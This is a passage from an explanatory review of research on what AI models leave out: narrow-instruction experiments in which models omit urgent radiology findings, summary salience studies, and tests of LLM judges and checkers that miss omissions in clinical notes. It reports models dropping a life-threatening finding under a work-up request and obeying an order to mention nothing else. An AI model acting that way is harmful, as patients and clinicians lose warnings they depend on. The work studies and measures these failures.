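What people are looking for matters much more. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 60 patients with known brain lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two other radiologists, told to look for that kind of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

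Hults and colleagues also warn that not every missed finding is inattentional blindness. A proper test needs an unexpected object, a main task that people can complete without noticing it, and a direct measure of noticing, such as asking people afterwards whether they saw the object. Many of the medical studies they reviewed don't meet these conditions.

### Measuring the gap

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, a preprint based on experiments from June 2026, tests whether a narrow instruction has a similar effect on AI models. The method is to give a model the same input twice, once with a narrow instruction and once with an open one that asks for everything important. If the model reports an urgent finding only under the open instruction, it was able to report the finding, and the narrow instruction made the difference. Shin calls that difference the *inattentional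 gap*:

gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

R is 1 if the response reports the urgent finding and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a written description of a chest scan might mention a nodule and a tension pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung under pressure and can quickly kill. If a model mentions both when asked to report all clinically significant findings, R(open) is 1. If it describes only the nodule when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, R(narrow) is 0, and the gap between the two scores is 1. If it mentions the pneumothorax both times, the gap is 0. Shin excludes items where the model leaves out the urgent finding even under the open instruction, because the model might be unable to recognise the problem. A model's overall gap is the average over the remaining items.

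This rule keeps a model's inability to detect a finding from counting as an omission, but it also prevents the gap from ever being negative. A model that mentioned each finding at random half the time, regardless of the instruction, would have a gap of 0.5. The measure is therefore most reliable when the model mentions nearly every finding under the open instruction.

### Requests for a nodule work-up

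That was the case for Shin's main experiment, which used 64 written radiology scenarios. Each combined one of eight descriptions of a nodule with one of eight urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, a widened aorta or free air under the diaphragm. Four models received every scenario under each of three instructions: "report all clinically significant findings", "provide a detailed work-up of the nodule", and "report only the nodule; do not mention anything else".

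Under the open instruction, all four models reported the urgent finding about 100% of the time. When asked for a work-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o reported it in 8% of the 64 scenarios, or about 5, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 9%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it in 48% and 53%, which still left out about half of the urgent findings. When ordered to mention nothing else, no model reported any of them.

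Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each response reported the finding. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so a warning at the end of a long work-up would not have counted. When Shin repeated the work-up request three weeks later and had the judges read the full responses, the two OpenAI models reported the finding in 19% to 20% of scenarios. These are the better figures to use for these models. They are about twice the original ones, but the models still left out the urgent finding in about four scenarios in five.

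In the second run, GPT-4o completed the requested work-up in 88% of scenarios and GPT-4o-mini in 91%. The models completed the work-up but left out the urgent finding in 69% to 75% of scenarios. A hospital that tested them only on describing nodules would therefore give them a good score.

Shin found a weaker effect in 36 driving scenarios that combined a vehicle ahead with an unrelated hazard, such as a child entering the road. When told to report the status of the vehicle ahead, the four models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of scenarios. When told to mention nothing else, they still did so in 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the weaker effect to the road hazards being more salient than the findings in the scans.

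A result in people is consistent with this. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people judged whether photographs of roads showed safe driving conditions. Only 10% failed to report a child running towards the road, but over half failed to report an adult or child standing close to it. But Shin's driving and radiology scenarios differ in subject and task as well as salience, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

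The scenarios also can't show whether GPT-4o gave dangerous findings any priority, because they contain no harmless findings for comparison. One could replace the pneumothorax with an old, healed rib fracture. If GPT-4o left out the fracture as often as the pneumothorax, danger made no difference to what it mentioned under a narrow request. If it left out the fracture more often, danger made some difference, but not enough to get most urgent findings into the report.

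### A star on a chest image

Shin also ran an image experiment that is closer to the gorilla studies. Shin made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by adding either a yellow star or a faint translucent disc over the left or right lung. The models had to count the pairs of ribs in one condition and describe everything they saw in the other, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The table shows the star results next to those for the written scenarios.

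| Model | Urgent finding, open instruction | Urgent finding, nodule work-up | Urgent finding, nodule only | Star, open instruction | Star, counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

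The two OpenAI models never mentioned the star or the disc while counting ribs. GPT-4o mentioned 21 stars in the open description but not in the rib count, and there were no cases of the reverse. If the instruction made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all 21 going the same way would be about one in a million. This also answers the objection that the gap can't be negative, since random variation would have produced some changes in the other direction.

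But the open instruction prompted the models to look for something artificial, so some might have reported an object even when there was none. To check this, Shin gave the models 11 of the original images without a star or disc. No model reported an artificial object while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no false reports, but GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 4 of the 11.

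Shin used a standard measure from signal detection theory to correct for such false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that can't tell the two kinds of image apart has a d′ of 0. GPT-4o reported the object in 38 of the 44 matching images that contained one. With a small correction for sample size, its hit rate is 0.856 and its false-alarm rate is 0.375. Their z values are 1.06 and −0.32, and subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.38. This was the lowest of the four models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest at 2.32. So all four could detect the objects, but GPT-4o's score of 0.96 for the star probably includes some lucky guesses.

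Shin later discovered that the 12 images included two duplicates, a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Leaving these out didn't reverse any of the comparisons. A more important limitation is that a yellow star isn't a threat. The experiment shows that a narrow task can keep a conspicuous object out of a response, but not whether the same happens with dangerous objects.

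### How narrow a request has to be

In another experiment, Shin used 24 of the radiology scenarios and varied the number of specific questions about the nodule. With no specific questions, the models reported the urgent finding every time. With one, the rate fell almost to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0.00 with one question to 0.88 with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero.

Response length may help explain this pattern. Responses averaged 189 characters with one question, 435 with two and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 for an open analysis. Shin concludes that the breadth of the requested output matters more than the workload, because a short answer to a narrow question leaves little room for anything else. That fits the Claude models, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models' longer answers still omitted the finding. The number of questions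 and the length of the answer also changed together. To separate their effects, one could ask for all significant findings in no more than 189 characters and check whether the answer mentions the pneumothorax.

Shin then gave the same 24 scenarios and the original three instructions to larger models from three companies. All of them reported every urgent finding under the open instruction. Under the two narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96% of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 0% to 9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reported none.

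GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, but its result is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help. GPT-5 often used its entire output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty response, which left only 9 scenarios for comparing the work-up with the open instruction, and 21 for the order to mention nothing else. Zero out of 9 is compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 28%. The missing responses are also the ones in which GPT-5 reasoned longest, and it may have considered mentioning the other finding in those cases.

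The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is firmer. In a further test, Shin forbade it to mention any other finding or any safety or ethical concern, and told it that doing so would count as failing the task. It still reported the urgent finding in 96% of the scenarios, so a narrow request doesn't always lead a model to omit one. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they train their models to weigh obedience against safety warnings. This is plausible, but only the developers could check it against their training methods.

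### Whether the models are only obeying

A model that writes only about the nodule may simply be doing what the user asked. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, because the experimenters had asked them to count passes. On this view, the prompt affects a model as the counting task affects a viewer, and obedience causes the omission in both cases.

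This reply fails when the model is ordered to mention nothing else. Viewers in the gorilla experiment were free to mention the gorilla, and half of them did not see it. A radiologist who sees a pneumothorax but leaves it out because of an explicit order has not suffered from inattentional blindness. The rates of zero under this order show that the models obey even when obedience is dangerous, but they do not measure what the models notice.

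The reply is more convincing for the work-up. A request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid the model to mention anything else, so the models that left out the tension pneumothorax were imposing a limit that the user had not stated. A human expert would not normally read the request that way. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how clinicians read images, radiologists are typically expected to report *incidental findings*, meaning potentially significant findings other than the one they were looking for. There is debate about how many of these to report, because many turn out to be harmless and lead to needless worry and treatment, but that concern hardly applies to a tension pneumothorax.

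These omissions are partly defensible because the scenarios are written descriptions. Someone must already have seen the pneumothorax to write it down, so a model might leave it out as something the user already knows. A colleague would probably mention it anyway, since doing so takes one sentence and the patient could die if the user doesn't know.

The experiments measure only the models' output, so even for the work-up they don't show that the models failed to detect the finding. A model might register the pneumothorax as urgent and then leave it out, or it might process the description differently because the instruction concerns the nodule. Shin attributes the effect to what the model reports, not what it perceives, and argues that transformers lack the limited capacity that causes the human effect. But the experiments can't rule out a difference in processing.

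Putting the description of the scan before the instruction could help separate these possibilities. Later text can't affect the computation at earlier tokens, so the model would compute the same keys and values for "tension pneumothorax" under both instructions. Any omission would then have to result from what the model does after reading the instruction. Researchers could also look for an internal danger signal at the "tension pneumothorax" tokens, like the one that rose with the dose of Tylenol, and check whether it reappears while the model writes its report.

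### Using a second model to find omissions

Shin also tested whether a second model could catch the omissions. GPT-4o-mini first wrote a report on each of 24 scenarios and left out the urgent finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It found all 24 omitted findings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the checker, itself left out about half of the urgent findings when Shin asked it for a work-up. It succeeded as a checker because it had a different task. A second model may not be necessary, since GPT-4o-mini also reported nearly every finding when it received the open instruction. Shin didn't compare the checker with the cheaper option of running the first model again with that instruction.

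Shin also tested the checker on 24 similar scenarios without an urgent finding, because a checker that flagged every report would catch every omission. It raised a false alert in three and correctly raised none in the other 21, a *specificity* of 0.88. One false alert disputed the report's classification of the nodule and its recommended follow-up. The other two were about missing statements that something was normal or unchanged. None of the three included an invented urgent finding.

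Three false alerts in 24 may still be too many for a busy hospital. If one report in a hundred omits an urgent finding, the checker would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one, and doctors who see mostly false alerts tend to start ignoring them. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain, because a checker that misses up to about 12% of omissions could still find all 24 by luck.

Another option is to change the original instruction. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, includes a prompt that tells a model to "flag important issues separately from the requested output". The developers tried this prompt on four models, and all four scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinical tasks. But the prompt also tells the model to ask about missing information and to check the user's assumptions, so the improvement may have come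 from those instructions instead.

Shin proposes that anyone certifying a narrowly focused AI system should first run it with an open instruction, then require it to report a fixed share of the same hazards during its normal task. This would catch GPT-4o's omissions, but a poor system could pass more easily than a good one, because it would recognise few hazards under the open instruction and so have little to leave out later.

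A broad instruction does not always produce a complete answer either. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested 30 models on the same cancer cases with differently worded requests. In one case, the answer to a broad request omitted a biopsy, a check for distant spread and routine blood tests, while the answer to a more focused request included all three. The focused request in that study asked about what the researchers were scoring, whereas Shin's narrow requests directed the models away from what was being scored. A broad instruction is therefore useful for comparison but does not guarantee a complete answer, so a certification test would also need a list of hazards that experts had prepared independently.

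### How firm the findings are

Shin is the only author, and no independent team appears to have repeated the results. Shin has published the judges' verdicts and the code, so replication should be fairly easy.

The 64 radiology scenarios also repeat material, because they combine only eight nodules with eight urgent findings. Shin recalculated the 95% intervals to allow for this repetition. Under the work-up request, the interval for the reporting rate is 0.00 to 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.33 to 0.73 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are still far below the rate of about 1.00 under the open instruction, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than exactly how large it is.

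Both judges were also among the models tested, which is a further concern. When Shin rescored Claude Haiku 4.5's responses using only the other judge, no rate changed by more than five percentage points. But two language models could agree and both be wrong, and no doctor systematically assessed whether the responses conveyed the danger.

Real scans would be a better test than invented descriptions. In a small pilot with chest X-rays, one model mentioned an enlarged heart when Shin asked for an open description but left it out when asked to count ribs. Shin could not measure the effect reliably, because the judges disagreed about the findings and some models refused to interpret the images. It would also help to give the written scenarios to radiologists, since nobody knows how many would mention the pneumothorax in a nodule work-up. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) used a similar design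 with people in *Don't blink*. They asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who*.

### What the models could have said about their omissions

Shin did not ask the models to explain their omissions. If GPT-4o had been asked why it left out the pneumothorax and had replied that the request was only about the nodule, the experiment would support that explanation, because changing the request was enough to make the model report the pneumothorax. But anyone who had read the request could have given the same explanation, just as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's research could explain the choices of people they had never met. The reply would be correct, but it would not show that the model had any special knowledge of itself, or whether it had registered the danger.

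The report GPT-4o wrote under the open instruction could expose some false explanations. If GPT-4o's explanation was that the pneumothorax was not clinically significant, the open report would contradict it by listing the pneumothorax among the significant findings. If the explanation was that GPT-4o overlooked the pneumothorax, the open report could not show whether that was true, because noticing something in one run doesn't prove that the model noticed it in another.

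Asking the model directly whether it noticed the pneumothorax would not help much either. Hults and colleagues recommend this question for people, who can no longer see the video or scan when they answer. A model still has the description in its context and can use the question as a clue to what to look for. It could then find the pneumothorax and answer yes, even if the pneumothorax had played no part in its first report.

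A denial would also be hard to interpret, even from a person. Nartker and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that people in such experiments are biased towards saying they noticed nothing, and that they remain partly sensitive to objects they fail to report.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave one explanation unprompted in Shin's experiments, introducing the pneumothorax as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". This sounds like a report of a conflict between two priorities, which is consistent with the model breaking the instruction. But it could equally be a phrase that the model learned to write before such warnings, whatever caused it to give this one.

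To learn more from explanations, researchers would have to vary the cause of the omission. They could make a model leave out the pneumothorax by asking only about the nodule in some runs, setting a very short length limit in others, and stating that the doctor already knows about it in the rest. Rerunning each prompt without its condition would confirm whether that condition caused the omission. The researchers could then check how often the model's explanation gives the right cause, and whether that is more often than a second model can identify it when given only the prompt and the finished report.

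## What models keep in summaries, what they say matters, and whether they can find what is missing

Shin's models left out a pneumothorax because the request steered them towards a nodule. A request for a summary is broader, but it limits the length, so the model still has to select what to keep. Researchers can compare that selection with the model's answer when they ask it which topics matter. If the two disagree, the answer is a poor guide to how the model summarises, even if it is sensible advice.

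### Measuring what a summary keeps

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for 13 models. They assumed that a model given a shorter word limit drops the least important information first, so they asked for summaries of each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracked what the models left out as the limit got shorter.

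The documents were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The researchers chose them partly because a model is unlikely to have seen many summaries of such texts during training.

To describe what the summaries contained, GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that they answered, such as which condition a trial treated. The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning, which left between 10 and 21 for each type of document. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each question from the full document and split its answer into separate claims. Another model checked which of those claims each summary supported. This gives a score for each question and summary:

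answerability = claims the summary supports ÷ claims in the full answer

A *salience map* is a table of these scores, with a row for each question and a column for each length. This example uses invented numbers for a single trial abstract.

| Question | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which condition did the trial treat? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
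| What was the main result? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| What harm did the treatment do? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| How did the trial assign patients to treatments? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The full answer about harm might contain four claims: some patients bled seriously, one of them died, the bleeding began in the first week, and nausea was common. If the 50-word summary mentions only the serious bleeding, it supports one of the four claims and scores 0.25. To map a whole collection, Trienes and colleagues averaged the scores in each cell over the documents that answer the question.

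The real maps showed a clear order. Even ten-word summaries of trials usually gave the focus of the study and the condition treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently, so the models didn't drop this kind of danger just because few abstracts mention it. But the models also kept biological markers, which aren't dangerous and appeared in only 40% of abstracts, so the result doesn't show that they kept adverse effects because of the danger.

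### Comparing ratings with summaries

The researchers then asked 18 experts, including three physicians for the clinical trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They gave each model nearly the same instructions five times, shuffling the questions each time. This produced three sets of scores: what the models' 200-word summaries kept, the models' importance ratings, and the experts' importance ratings.

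Trienes and colleagues compared these sets with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Suppose the model in the example rates harm 5, the main result 4, the condition 3 and the assignment of patients 2. Its 200-word summary puts the condition first and harm third. The rank differences are 2 for both the condition and harm, and 0 for the other questions, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. This model says that harm matters most, but a reader of its summaries would not guess it.

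The table gives the real results, averaged over the four document types. In comparisons involving summaries, the random baseline used text picked at random from each document.

| Comparison | Random baseline | GPT-4o | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, repeated runs | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ratings, repeated runs | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| A model's ratings and its own summaries | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
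| A model's ratings and the experts' ratings | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| A model's summaries and the experts' ratings | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Trienes and colleagues conclude from the first row that the models have a highly consistent sense of what matters. But randomly picked text scored 0.92 on the same measure. Because the scores average over dozens of documents, almost any fixed procedure, even random selection, puts the questions in much the same order each time. A stricter comparison, which checked whether repeated summaries included the same individual claims, gives better evidence of consistency. Agreement there was about 0.75 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models chose fairly consistently, though less so than 0.98 suggests.

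The random baseline is also close to the models' score in the last row, where their summaries matched the experts' ratings at 0.24 and random text matched them at 0.22. Trienes and colleagues take the low figure to mean that models and people differ about what is important. But the comparison may be too insensitive to show whether they do, since it barely separates GPT-4o from chance.

The experts also disagreed with one another, which limits how closely a model can agree with them as a group. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for linguistics papers and 0.16 for astrophysics papers.

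The evidence for a mismatch between a model's ratings and its own summaries is stronger, because the random baseline for this comparison is close to zero. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached a correlation of 0.56, and the worst, OLMo, only 0.12. Changes in the ratings between runs explain part of the mismatch, but not most of it in the stronger models. The standard correction for unreliable measurements divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two consistencies. For GPT-4o, this raises the correlation only to 0.50 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.98), or about 0.58.

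### Whose priorities the ratings describe

GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' ratings (0.53) about as well as they matched its own summaries (0.50). The correlations among the experts average 0.37, so GPT-4o agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. We would expect this if GPT-4o was giving a general opinion about what matters in, say, a clinical trial, which it could have learned from the many texts on the subject.

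There is some evidence that GPT-4o's ratings also reflected its own habits. They were a better guide to its summaries than the experts' ratings, which matched the summaries at only 0.25. But this doesn't establish *privileged access*, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Even models from different companies tended to keep similar things, so another model's ratings might predict GPT-4o's summaries just as well. Comparing each model's summaries with other models' ratings would test this.

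In one example from the study, the model's ratings differed from what its summaries kept. Physicians gave statistical results in clinical trials the highest possible rating, 5.0. The model rated them 4.0 on average, explaining that they are essential for judging whether findings are valid. On the same scale, the amount its summaries kept converted to only 2.5, so someone who asked the model about its priorities would expect more statistics than they would get. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because a full answer about statistical results can contain a dozen figures, and a summary that gives only the most important one supports few of the claims in that answer.

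Trienes and colleagues describe these ratings as a test of introspection, which is also doubtful. The researchers asked how important a topic is in a certain type of document, which is a question about documents. A model can answer it correctly and still write summaries that don't reflect its answer. Researchers could test introspection more directly by asking a model whether its 50-word summary of a particular abstract would mention the serious bleeding, then requesting the summary and checking. None of this work involved training a model to report the weight it gives each factor, which might produce better reports.

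People may show the same gap. Trienes and colleagues warn that their experts' ratings may not reflect how people write summaries, and they did not ask the experts to write any. If a physician's ratings matched the physician's own summaries at only 0.33, the models' result would look much less like a failure of self-knowledge peculiar to models.

It would help to compare model summaries with human summaries. *Attention Flows* (2026) does this for novels, tracing each sentence of a summary to the chapters it draws on. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) notes that asking people to mark important sentences gives unstable results, which is a reason to use summaries instead. But using summaries as the standard also assumes that they are a good measure of what is salient, an assumption that *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026) acknowledges making without proof.

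### Newer models and real readers

Trienes and colleagues tested only models from 2023 and 2024. The stronger models' ratings were generally more consistent and matched their summaries more closely, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

More recent evidence suggests that current models are quite good at picking out what readers want to keep. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used passages that people had highlighted for themselves on a service run by the company both researchers work for. They took 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least twelve readers, asked models to rank the sentences by importance, and kept the top 20% of each ranking.

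Readers tend to mark sentences that are long or come early, so a method that favours such sentences would seem to share their judgement. To control for this, the researchers compared each marked sentence with unmarked ones of similar length and position in the same document. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the marked sentences and 19.9% of the comparison sentences. Averaged by document, the difference was 19.6 percentage points. The difference for a word-counting method from 1958 was 8.8 points, so word frequencies account for part of what the readers chose.

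The researchers also measured how well one reader's marks predicted those of the others, using the 92 documents where a reader had marked enough sentences. A single reader scored 0.182, GPT-5.4 scored 0.184 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.230. On this measure, a current model predicts what a group of readers will mark about as well as one of those readers does. But the advantage shrinks when fewer sentences are kept. In the main test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.196 to 0.083 when only 5% of the sentences were kept.

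Nakayashiki and Watanabe regard the conflict between their results and those of Trienes and colleagues as unresolved. The ordinary readers marked pages they had chosen to read, while the experts rated topics in the abstract. The newer models also ranked sentences instead of writing summaries. Either difference could matter as much as the improvement in the models.

When Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked the model which sentences were most important to keep, it scored 0.158. When they asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight, it scored 0.074, although the score measures how well it predicts those highlights. A small change in the question can therefore produce a noticeably different ranking. This bears on how far to trust a model's stated priorities, since it may have no single order of importance to state. Nakayashiki and Watanabe did not compare these rankings with the models'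 own summaries, so the gap that Trienes and colleagues found could have narrowed or widened since.

### Finding deleted lines

A doctor who distrusts a summary could ask the model what the summary leaves out, rather than asking about priorities. To answer reliably, the model must be able to notice what is missing from a text. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this ability in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. An ordinary program that compares two files could solve the task perfectly.

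They scored the answers with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the listed lines that really were missing, with *recall*, the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, six of which are missing, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Listing every line of the original would give perfect recall but very low precision.

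Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model exceeded 40% on computer code. Scores also fell when fewer lines were missing, so a single missing allergy would be one of the hard cases. Fu and colleagues suggest that several deleted lines in a row are easier to reproduce than isolated ones.

The same models were much better at finding additions. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them, with F1 scores of about 99.5%. This comparison exaggerates how much easier additions are to find than deletions, though, because a sentence about Harry Potter is conspicuous in a nineteenth-century poem, while nothing similar draws attention to a deleted line. Inserting lines from other poems by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

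Fu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the attention mechanism. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, and therefore no keys for a query to match. Because attention weights always add up to one, a query for the line's counterpart returns a mixture of whatever else is there rather than an empty result. The model has to infer from that mixture that something is missing.

As a test, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would help even a person comparing the two texts by hand.

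Newer results show that the difficulty is not built into transformers in general. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. Code remained difficult for this model, but the details of the test also had a large effect, since it scored 23.4% in one implementation and 44.7% in another.

A model could solve *AbsenceBench* and still be unable to check a summary for omissions. The benchmark uses a nearly complete copy of the source, so every difference counts as an error. A summary is meant to leave out most of its source, so the checker has to decide which missing details should have been included.

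### Checking clinical notes

This harder problem now matters in practice because doctors use AI *scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits of scribes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. Since people can't check every note, companies often use a *judge*, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges detect omissions. In a separate study, the same team had found a verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The largest group of failures concerned missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication, so the example of the doctor and the missing penicillin allergy is realistic.

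To test the judges, the researchers needed notes with known omissions. Clinicians' notes in two public collections differed from their own transcripts in an average of 7 to 11 important ways, so the researchers could not treat them as complete. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to match the list, and removed one fact to create a flawed version. For comparison, they made other flawed versions by adding or altering something. The main test used 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

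They first measured *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a worse score than the intact one, counting each tie as half. If a judge ranks 30 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 60 and gets 10 wrong, the result is 0.60. Guessing gives 0.50. Each of the eight designs in the table uses one of two instructions, one of two answer formats and either one or eight calls to the judge.

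| What the judge must check | Answer | Calls | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the transcript supports the note | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Whether the transcript supports the note | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Whether the transcript supports the note | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Whether the transcript supports the note | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
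| Support, and whether anything important is missing | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support, and whether anything important is missing | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support, and whether anything important is missing | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support, and whether anything important is missing | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The four designs in the upper half of the table were not told to look for omissions, so their poor results are not surprising. More importantly, explicitly asking about missing information, as the designs in the lower half did, helped only slightly. The best design ranked critical omissions correctly somewhat more often (0.683) than minor ones (0.568), which suggests that serious omissions affected its scores a little more. The other designs did not show this pattern.

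In practice, a judge sees one note without an intact version to compare it with. Under this condition, the best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With yes-or-no answers, asking about completeness raised detection to about 42%, but the judge also flagged 32% of the intact notes. Better wording, more calls and software that automatically rewrites prompts mostly changed how readily the judge flagged notes, without making it much better at telling incomplete notes from intact ones.

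People don't seem to have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why absence is harder to check than presence

A judge can check a note for false statements by looking in the transcript for support for each sentence. To check for omissions, it has to work out from the transcript what the note should contain, then look for each item in the note. The question "Is anything missing?" doesn't specify what those items are.

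*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar problem outside medicine. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as words with a particular meaning. They suggested about one unnecessary addition even when a list was complete, but when two items were missing, they recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. GPT-5.1 added items more readily but was no better at finding the missing ones.

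This may also explain why the checker in Shin's experiment found every omission, since each description contained little besides a nodule and one emergency. In the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, a judge had to consider about 38 relevant facts.

Fox and colleagues' successful remedy was to check each note for specific facts instead of searching for whatever was missing. Their system first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then removed unsupported facts, graded the severity of the rest, and checked whether each one appeared in the note. It flagged the note if a critical fact was absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones.

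A single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one caught 36.9% of the omissions, with 6.2% false alarms. The automatic rewriting software had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked only after the researchers gave the judge more room to reason. It caught 58.9% of the critical omissions, compared with 39.7% for the longer procedure. The advantage of the longer procedure is that it identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to check.

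The researchers then tested which part of the procedure mattered. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Adding a ready-made list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.786. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest. More reasoning alone raised the ordinary judge to 0.670, so extra computation helped but did not fully replace the list and separate verdicts.

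Averaging the separate verdicts loses much of their benefit. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the total, so a summary could omit an allergy and still score high for completeness.

Both methods almost always failed when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the rule about critical facts caught none. This is partly a matter of definition, since the fact is still in the note. But it can still be a problem if an examination finding appears only in the conclusion, because a later reader won't know whether anyone observed it.

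Results may well be weaker elsewhere. The method closely resembles how the researchers built their test, which could have given it an advantage, although a cruder procedure with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. One of the judges they tested comes from their own production system, and the physician who checked their results is also an author. On notes from real scribes, the single prompt's threshold no longer worked. It flagged any note scoring below a perfect 10, which would have included 44.2% of the notes without a verified problem.

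### Learning importance from clinicians

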